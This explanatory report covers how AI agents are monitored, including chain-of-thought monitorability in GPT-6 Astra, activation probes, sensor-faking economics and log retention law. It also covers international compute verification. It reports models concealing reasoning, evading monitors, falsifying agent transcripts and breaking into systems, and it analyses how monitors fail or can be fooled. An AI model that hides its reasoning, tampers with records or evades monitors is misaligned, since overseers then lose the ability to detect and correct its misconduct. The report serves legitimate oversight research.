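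OpenAI also examined how training affects monitorability, but in only two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs could have a different effect. OpenAI's earlier post *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the content of a chain of thought, because this can make it less honest without stopping misbehaviour.

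A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing size and found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The comparison is tentative because OpenAI trained each model only once. Operators can use this approach only if a smaller model can do the job, which may not be true of the hardest work.

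Questioning the model after it has answered, such as by asking whether it used a hint, takes fewer resources. This helped most when the model had reasoned little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, since a monitor that read only the reply improved less. An operator could reserve such questions for the small share of activity that reaches the later stages of a cascade.

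### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that read only actions and answers scored higher on Astra, but one that read everything, as OpenAI's production system does, scored lower for most lengths.

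Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared only longer chains, matched for length, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion.

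The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluations before the release. The table combines some of AISI's results with OpenAI's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on competition maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of thought that followed an instruction about their own wording or content (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
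| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The first row therefore implies that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve problems that would take a person more than eight times as long as the ones Sol can solve. AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems during training.

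The second and third rows show how well a model can control its chain of thought, for instance by writing only in lowercase when told to. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this only 0.3% of the time in chains of 10,000 characters, which OpenAI considered reassuring. Longer chains are harder to control, so the March figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. But in the March study, reinforcement learning made models much less able to control their reasoning, while Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't yet know why, though it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

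A model that can follow instructions about its reasoning will not necessarily use that ability to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared models' control over their reasoning with their monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test. However, when OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better at this in some tests.

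Astra did much worse at concealing work that it could do only by writing it out. OpenAI gave it maths problems to solve secretly during a coding job, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that read everything always detected the hidden work. This is encouraging, but the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, and in real use the hidden task would be unknown.

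The lower number of flags for Astra in the last row of the table could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms, there were about 81 cases. Astra could have had the same number if the monitor caught only 42% of them. A drop from 90% to 42% seems unlikely for actions such as deleting files, which appear in the tool calls whatever the model writes. Still, a developer that sees alerts fall after a new release needs to measure recall again before concluding that incidents have fallen too.

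A model's written reasoning can also be hard for a person to follow or omit steps needed to reach the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures both problems, and several frontier models did well on both measures in 2025. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. AISI also had trouble obtaining the summaries that outside users receive in place of Astra's original reasoning. Up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

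OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. But it said that similar decreases in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It also said that it would not accept further decreases beyond a limit, which it did not specify, without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

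### Can a longer record make a monitor worse?

AISI later used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor to read records of simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed the rule-breaking in 19% of these records when it read only the actions, and in 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

The system card that contains this result doesn't explain it or give the number of records. One possibility is that a language model gives a single verdict on everything it reads, so a plausible explanation can outweigh a suspicious action. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

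An operator can avoid this kind of loss by running both checks separately and flagging any record that either one flags. In AISI's test, this combination would have missed at most 19% of violations, because it would keep every flag from the check on actions. It would also take more computation and produce the false alarms of both checks. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors generally did better with the full record than with actions alone, so the AISI result is a reason to test each monitor both ways rather than to discard the chain of thought.

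*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, also from October 2026, reports monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families even when experiments showed that they needed the chain of thought to get the answer. Researchers could previously explain such failures by supposing that the model had reached its answer some other way and written a justification afterwards. The result suggests that a model's need to write out its reasoning may protect overseers less than it seems to. These open models are not the most advanced, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a model like Astra.

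The decrease in monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had rewarded them for keeping it short. The method also improved monitorability in models that had not deteriorated. thezvi is more pessimistic and expects OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

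Training for monitorability also puts pressure on the chain of thought, so it has to avoid the problem OpenAI warned about in 2025. A model might learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor used in training. To find out, a developer would need to test the model with different monitors and on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Changes in model design could also affect monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that models that reason in numbers instead of words would show less of their thinking. But not every new design makes monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts a block of text and refines it, instead of writing one token at a time. The model was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote less reasoning on every test.

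### What activations can add

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to pass through its activations, so they contain evidence that a short or empty chain of thought leaves out. OpenAI is investigating activations as an alternative to the chain of thought, but they are hard to interpret. A probe produces only a score, and researchers have to work out what it measures by testing the probe on cases where they already know the answer.

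Probes have done well enough on such tests to be useful. But the word "emergency" alone could cause errors in the probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested, so good average results don't establish that a probe measures what its name suggests.

Probes are harder to validate for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it sends a language model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. But this finds only the misses that the language model detects. If the probes missed 400 incidents in a year, the sample would contain about 20 of them. If the language model detected 12 of those, OpenAI would estimate that the probes had missed 240.

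Researchers could make such comparisons more systematic by testing probes on the same evaluations as chain-of-thought monitors, as OpenAI suggested in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* begins to do this, reporting that its training improved the predictions of both activation probes and chain-of-thought monitors. These tests still require researchers to know the right answers, which is a bigger problem when a system has information that people lack.

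### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this obstacle with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the locks and other machinery, while the owners watch through a camera. The system considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to the owners.

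Some plans keep thieves out, but under another, a thief takes the diamond and a picture of it ends up in front of the camera. The owners would approve of the video in either case, because it shows a diamond. Yet to correctly predict the video of the picture, the system presumably has to represent somewhere in its activations that the diamond is gone. ARC asks how to train a "reporter", a program that reads the activations and truthfully answers whether the diamond is still there.

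The obvious method, training the reporter on cases where people know the answer, can't distinguish between two very different reporters. One reports the information the system has, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people understand the situation, which includes all the training cases. They differ when the video is misleading, which is when the owners need a truthful answer.

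When researchers train a probe to detect deception, all of its examples of deception are ones that people recognised or set up themselves. The probe might learn to detect that a model is saying something it represents as false, or only that a person would find the statement suspicious. More examples of the same kind wouldn't show which it had learned.

### Adding sensors until cheating is the harder job

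The owners could instead add more sensors, such as scales under the diamond, a second camera of a different design, a laser through the stone and a seal on the door, and protect each one against interference. A system that looks for the easiest way to produce good readings will guard the diamond if faking all the sensors consistently takes more work, so the sensors don't have to be impossible to fake.

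Suppose guarding the diamond takes 100 units of effort and faking each sensor takes 15. Faking six sensors would take 90 units, so cheating would still be easier. A seventh sensor raises the total to 105 and makes honest work easier. This holds only if each sensor adds its full 15 units. If all seven send their readings through one computer, and taking over that computer takes 40 units, then cheating takes only 40 units no matter how many more sensors are added.

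The proposal also fails if doing the job honestly is too difficult. The owners would need 67 sensors against a thief so skilled that guarding the diamond takes 1,000 units, and no number of sensors would be enough if no plan could stop the thief. This is a practical concern, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

A plan can defeat monitoring without interfering with any sensor. A thief might leave a replica with the right weight and appearance, and every instrument would give a correct reading. The owners can add a test that detects this replica, but they have to think of it first, and a more capable system may find methods they haven't considered.

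Greater capability can make guarding easier as well as faking. If a new system finds both half as hard, seven sensors are still enough. The owners need more sensors only if faking becomes easier faster than guarding does, and that will vary from job to job. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample is enough for it to reject a proposal. A company protecting ordinary systems can reasonably accept a lower standard, because varied and well-protected sensors still rule out many easy ways to cheat.

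### From thought experiment to real records

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) let researchers test the problem on language models. It provides four text datasets, in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. Researchers know the measurements are accurate in some examples. In the others, the measurements may all be positive because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them, and a detection method has to tell which.

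The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection. The models were much weaker than today's, and they analysed ready-made examples instead of choosing whether to tamper. The paper called for better benchmarks and detection methods, and for experiments that train a model to act and measure the results directly.

METR's investigators have since found false entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI replied that the logs its monitors used were unaffected.

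Whether false entries can mislead a monitor depends on who can write to the record it reads. An operator can keep its own copy of each tool call on a server the agent can't change, and use hashes to detect later edits. But neither method shows that the original content was true. If a file says that a manager approved a payment, the log will accurately record the agent reading that file even if the manager never approved it. The monitor has to check the approval against a source the agent can't edit, such as the manager's own account.

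### When five sensors fail together

Suppose an operator has five sensors and each misses 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, all five miss one violation in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that disables all five at once, such as a fault in the computer that collects their readings. The shared cause affects 1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1), so all five sensors miss about one violation in 100, a thousand times as many as when the misses are independent.

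| Number of sensors | Violations that all of them miss, if failures are independent | Violations that all of them miss, if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0000% |

The second sensor is well worth having in either case. After the third, extra sensors hardly help unless the operator also addresses the shared cause of misses. Cutting the proportion of misses with a shared cause from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the lowest possible miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, which adding sensors of the same kind could not do.

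An operator might make sensors and monitors less likely to fail together by sending readings to separate computers, buying sensors from different suppliers, or using monitors from different AI developers. Layers of data centre verification may also fail together if they rely on the same facility. In software, five copies of a monitor built on the same model may cost five times as much as one and miss nearly the same incidents.

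An operator can detect a shared cause of sensor failures fairly quickly by staging violations. If it stages 300, it should expect all five sensors to miss about three in the example with a shared cause, but only 0.003 if the sensors fail independently. Even one joint miss would therefore be strong evidence that the failures share a cause.

The 1% figure also assumes that violations happen independently of whether the sensors work. If the watched system could recognise when all five fail, it could commit violations only then, and the sensors might miss every one. The floor would then depend on what the system knows about its overseers, which an operator can't estimate from ordinary failures.

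The diamond's owners can also open the vault at random times and have an expert examine the stone, which takes only a few minutes. But if an agent spends a month on a research problem and reports that it found no solution, an expert could need another month to find out whether it really tried.

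## What do privacy, commercial secrecy and law allow to be monitored?

The logs that could reveal an agent's misconduct also contain its users' medical questions, legal problems and business plans. A company that can afford to store a complete record may still have no right to keep it or to show it to anyone who could check it.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some businesses won't send confidential data to a provider that stores it, so OpenAI offers them Zero Data Retention. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company never logs these customers' prompts or the answers. It normally removes other API customers' data from its logs after 30 days, and erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it.

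A provider that stores no requests or answers can still check them as they pass through. A probe or classifier can read a request while it is in memory and block the answer before the software discards both. But the provider can't examine them later. Anthropic found out in August 2026 about a January break-in by one of its models only because it had kept the records. Under a 30-day limit, they would have been deleted months earlier.

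The provider also can't connect events across runs. If the bank's agents open one wrong file in each of 50 runs, each case may look like a slip, and only someone who can compare the runs will notice a pattern. The bank can compare them if it keeps its own copy, which costs little. Its contract with the provider could require it to keep a copy and hand over the relevant part after a serious alert.

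### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it difficult to record all text about identifiable people and decide later what to read, even though text is cheap to store. A company must have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions such as records the company is legally required to keep.

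Catching agents that misbehave is a specific purpose for keeping logs, unlike the possibility that they might be useful someday. The bank would have to decide in advance how long it needs each kind of record and who may read it. It could probably justify keeping records longer for agents that make payments than for those that summarise meetings.

### An order to keep everything

A court can override a company's deletion rules. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) reports that the New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for allegedly training its models on the newspaper's work without permission. The Times and other news organisations later argued that conversations OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence.

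On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), applied even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang refused to reconsider, and in June a district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

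The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with Zero Data Retention, for whom there was nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved on 9 October. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to go on preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

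The dispute then moved to records that OpenAI keeps anyway, which number in the tens of billions according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the court rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and produce only certain conversations. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

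The preservation order did not make OpenAI's systems easier to oversee. The company stored the preserved conversations separately, and a small legal and security team could use them only to meet legal obligations. The order may even have made oversight harder by giving customers a new reason to prefer a contract under which no record exists, since a company that keeps logs for safety can't promise that nobody will demand them for another purpose.

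### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs so that people can trace what an AI system did. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which are either put to sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, or part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The bank's agents would probably count as high-risk if they help decide who gets credit.

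*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and the organisation using the system need in order to monitor it. The article doesn't list these events for most systems, so it is unclear whether the bank would have to log its agents' chains of thought, or even every file they open.

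The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result, so they also record what human reviewers did.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so the bank doesn't have to obtain records held by its model provider or a credit agency. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers, again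 only for logs they control.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the logging articles but did not change them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready.

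A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. If the bank introduced its agents in November 2027 and made no significant changes to their design, it could run them for years without a logging duty under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so these logging rules wouldn't have covered them even if the test had taken place in Europe after 2027.

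Record-keeping duties outside the EU tend to be either broader or narrower than the EU's. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not they use AI. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This is eight times the EU's six-month minimum, but the duty applies only to decisions about jobs.

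### Patterns without names

Anthropic built a tool called Clio that shows analysts only groups of similar conversations, so the company can learn from conversations without having staff read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software then groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

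Looking across many conversations can reveal misuse that is invisible in a single one. Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts generating spam to influence search engines. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

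But the rule that protects individuals also hides individual incidents. If a group needs at least 50 conversations to be reported, the bank agent's stray file access will never appear. Some other tools offer differential privacy, a formal guarantee that strictly limits how much one person's data can change the result. This would hide a single incident even more reliably. These summaries are therefore useful for spotting widespread problems, but no amount of computing will make them a substitute for checking individual runs.

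The published analysis also excluded business and API customers, so it would not have covered agents like the bank's. Banning accounts requires someone to trace a pattern back to them, so the names still exist somewhere even if the analyst can't see them.

Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio several imperfect layers of protection rather than a formal privacy guarantee, which is hard to apply to written descriptions. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no group whose description contained private data, but the sample was fairly small for this purpose. If each group had at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 groups, and finding no leaks in 100 groups is consistent with a leak rate of about 3%. A large run produces thousands of groups, so that rate would mean dozens of leaks.

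In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. An outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations, and the answers were almost always correct. On average, a smaller share of conversations was vulnerable when Clio analysed more of them. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described protections it was exploring, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these will be enough without a formal guarantee.

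In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies using Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) says that the researchers never saw raw conversations and could publish findings inconvenient for the company. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

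Anthropic could still remove confidential information and descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why. Imperial College London audited the data for privacy and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers with the abilities and motives that wider access could create. The findings are compatible because the audit examined particular data sets, while the experiment examined what a determined attacker might achieve.

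In the pilot, hiding the conversations also meant that nobody could read the originals to check whether a badly worded question had sorted them into misleading categories. The outside teams practised on a public dataset, but some questions that worked well there failed on real Claude traffic. The machine summaries are very cheap, but they need human review to be safe to share. According to Anthropic's (2026) appendix, staff reviewed every group by hand before sharing anything. Anthropic calls this process slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet determined whether it can expand it.

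### Flagged cases and hashes

A company that needs to catch individual incidents can have a monitor read everything and show people only what it flags. In the bank example, a compliance officer would open only 86 of the 8,000 runs, which is far less intrusive than reading them all. But 80 of the 86 were false alarms, so the officer would read the private details of 80 applications in which nothing had gone wrong.

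For a consumer chatbot with 100 million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give reviewers grounds to open 100,000 private conversations every day. Lowering the false positive rate protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time. A provider can also send alerts to its business customer, such as a bank, instead of to its own staff. The bank already has access to its clients' files, so fewer new people see them, but this works only if the bank has someone to read the alerts.

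Hashes can hide the content completely from an outside verifier, as in the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, but they still reveal traffic patterns. If each hash covers 150 packets, the verifier can count the hashes to estimate how much traffic the data centre handles and when it is busiest, which a competitor might pay to know.

The larger difficulty is that the operator has to keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. If the operator erases a conversation at a user's request, or has a no-retention contract with a customer, it can't answer a challenge about that data, and a verifier can't tell whether the operator deleted the data for a legitimate reason or to hide something.

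A time limit on challenges would reduce the conflict. If the verifier had to make its 3,200 random challenges within 30 days, or about 107 a day, the operator could delete the records soon afterward. The law would have to require the operator to keep the records until then, and customers with no-retention contracts would have to accept an exception. But a verifier who became suspicious after six months would have no records left to examine.

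### Watching AI and watching people

A log of an agent's work is also a record of the person instructing it. If a company monitors nearly all the traffic from its employees' coding agents, it has a detailed account of what those employees tried, how long they took and what they didn't understand. The EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that requirement doesn't let workers block its use.

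The same software could also summarise messages between people. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse a system like Clio. At Clio's published cost, summarising a billion conversations would take about $490,000 of computing. Until recently, a government that intercepted a billion messages would have needed a vast number of people to read them, and the expense of hiring them gave everyone some protection.

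Physical sensors such as power meters raise less of a concern, so the surveillance objection is strongest against logs of behaviour.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a thought experiment with far more extreme monitoring, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. Developers monitor AI agents with similar cascades, in which only flagged activity gets further review.

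Bostrom calculated that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of global economic output if the cost fell to a hypothetical $140 or so per person per year. Monitoring 7.7 billion people at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which was roughly 1.2% of world output in 2019 at market exchange rates, or 0.8% after adjusting for price differences between countries.

The budget is 1.6 cents per person per hour, so whether it is enough depends heavily on how often an officer has to review an alarm. If each review takes 15 minutes at $20 an hour, one false alarm per person per year would cost $5, which fits easily. One a day would cost $1,825 a year, or 13 times the budget. Even one a year would mean 21 million alarms a day worldwide, which would take about 660,000 officers working eight hours a day to review.

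Bostrom considers such a system because someone might invent a technology that makes mass destruction easy. He imagines that people could have built nuclear weapons from common materials instead of rare ones. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the world would have 7,700 potential attackers. Punishing attackers afterward would be useless, so governments would have to stop every one beforehand. He doesn't claim that such a technology is certain to appear, and he accepts that the monitoring system could serve a tyranny.

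Critics give that last danger more weight. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance could help a totalitarian government stay in power, and that a world government would be especially dangerous because it would have no freer rivals. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), Émile Torres objects to Bostrom's broader reasoning, in which a large enough hypothetical catastrophe can seem to justify almost any measure in the present. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a catastrophe would be worse than intrusive policing, but the strength of that answer depends on how likely each outcome is, which nobody can reliably estimate.

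For now, governments can oversee advanced AI without monitoring everyone, by monitoring the large data centres used to train frontier models. This becomes less effective as dangerous abilities spread to models that run on a few servers. Governments could then monitor the people who own such machines, or accept that some misuse will go undetected and put more effort into defences such as secure software and protection against disease.

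## How long would an international monitoring system take to build, and at what cost?

Governments that agreed to monitor large data centres could probably start counting the chips in them within a year. Equipment that shows what the chips are computing would take longer, mainly because engineers have yet to build and test most of it.

### What is ready and what needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspections are usable today. Secure counters inside a chip that record how much computing it has done, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Ansari points out that a treaty between rivals would depend most on the methods that still need research. A domestic regulator can order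 a company to open its books, but a foreign government needs evidence that doesn't rely on the company's honesty.

Scher and Thiergart estimated development times in 2024, assuming that governments strongly supported the work.

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A registry of who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | Under 2 years |
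| Chips that report their location by answering timed messages | 2–4 years |
| Seals and other measures that reveal tampering | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
| Strong security built into new chips | 3–5 years |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* arrives at a similar order, with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews first and the technical layers later.

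Even the measures that are ready can be hard to carry out well. Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't watch a site continuously. The most demanding audits, in which inspectors arrive at short notice, take hardware apart and look for active deception, are also much harder than counting chips on site. According to earlier work that Ansari cites, such audits were not yet feasible, for organisational as well as technical reasons.

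The estimates for new hardware give the time needed once serious work begins. Seventeen months after Scher and Thiergart published their estimate, Ansari still listed the secure processor as an idea without a working prototype. Hardly anyone had funded the work, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

### Fitting devices to old chips or waiting for new ones

A treaty could require manufacturers to build monitoring into every new chip, or require operators to attach monitoring devices to the chips they already have.

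New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre.

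Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Rapid growth in sales shrinks the share of computing power that old chips provide. If the computing power sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retired any chips, those sold before the change would provide 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year (1 ÷ 2.5), 16% after two and under 3% after four. But the old chips would all still exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and a group that controlled even 1% of them would have about 200,000, enough for a giant data centre.

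Retrofitting would cover those chips sooner, in two to three years total, because the secure processor in the table could be simpler and slower than the AI chip beside it, and so quicker to produce. But somebody first has to find the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities for only 15%. By December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power. A treaty would require operators to declare the rest, but those planning to cheat would leave some out.

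Retrofitting is also safer because an operator can replace a flawed device, whereas a flaw in the AI chip itself may be impossible to repair. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The paper warns that precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them, but it gives no price. If each sensor cost $500 including installation, or under 2% of the price of an H100, covering 20.2 million chips would cost about $10 billion. Using one sensor for each server of eight chips would cut the total to $1.3 billion but make the measurements less precise. At an hour per server, installation would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 technicians.

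These approaches work best together. Inspectors and cameras could cover declared sites in the first year, retrofitted devices could follow two or three years later, and secure chips could gradually take over in the 2030s.

### Prototypes and who is paying for them

The 2026 prototypes are small. The experiments with power sensors used single chips, and the gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a software simulation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence will reach far more chips, but it tracks the equipment of customers who opt in and wasn't designed for a rival government to check.

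Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate a physical version of the gateway device, with parts that cost less than the team's time. Five engineers paid $250,000 a year each would cost $625,000 for six months. The demonstration would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one server to check the results. A full data centre would need many more gateways of the same kind and would give attackers many more places to look for a weakness.

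In one pilot on working hardware, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used a related technology, Confidential Computing, to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. A treaty would need that ability, since governments won't hand over their best models for inspection. But the pilot's partners wanted it to succeed, and according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, skilled attackers could probably break current versions of the technology.

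The same paper reports grants of $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s, for research on secure processors that sit beside AI chips. In 2025 a funder announced that it expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of work on chip security.

The paper recommends developing and piloting the devices, then having the best available attackers try to break them before mass production starts. Skipping the attacks would save time at first but could mean recalling millions of devices later. Governments could pay for the work before mass production without signing a treaty, which would shorten the wait if they later wanted one.

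### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It has safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations in more than 180 countries. In a typical recent year, its inspectors made around 3,000 visits and spent about 14,000 days in the field, and it had roughly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place. Its regular budget for this work is about €150 million a year, or around €115,000 per location and €50,000 per visit. Some governments also make voluntary contributions.

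Inspectors monitoring AI could copy much of the IAEA's method. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors count it, seal it, leave cameras behind and return to check that nothing has changed. The IAEA also examines facilities during construction, so that it knows about any hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. Ansari argues that the equipment only needs to show inspectors evidence of tampering, not prevent it, because secretly altering thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a powerful state.

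The timing of nuclear inspections carries over less well to AI. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because building a weapon from it takes time. A frontier training run also takes months, so monthly checks might catch one before it finished. But an operator can switch a data centre from permitted work to running a dangerous model within minutes. Counting chips, unlike counting uranium, would not reveal the switch, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Someone who finishes training a forbidden model can also copy it to another country without moving any chips.

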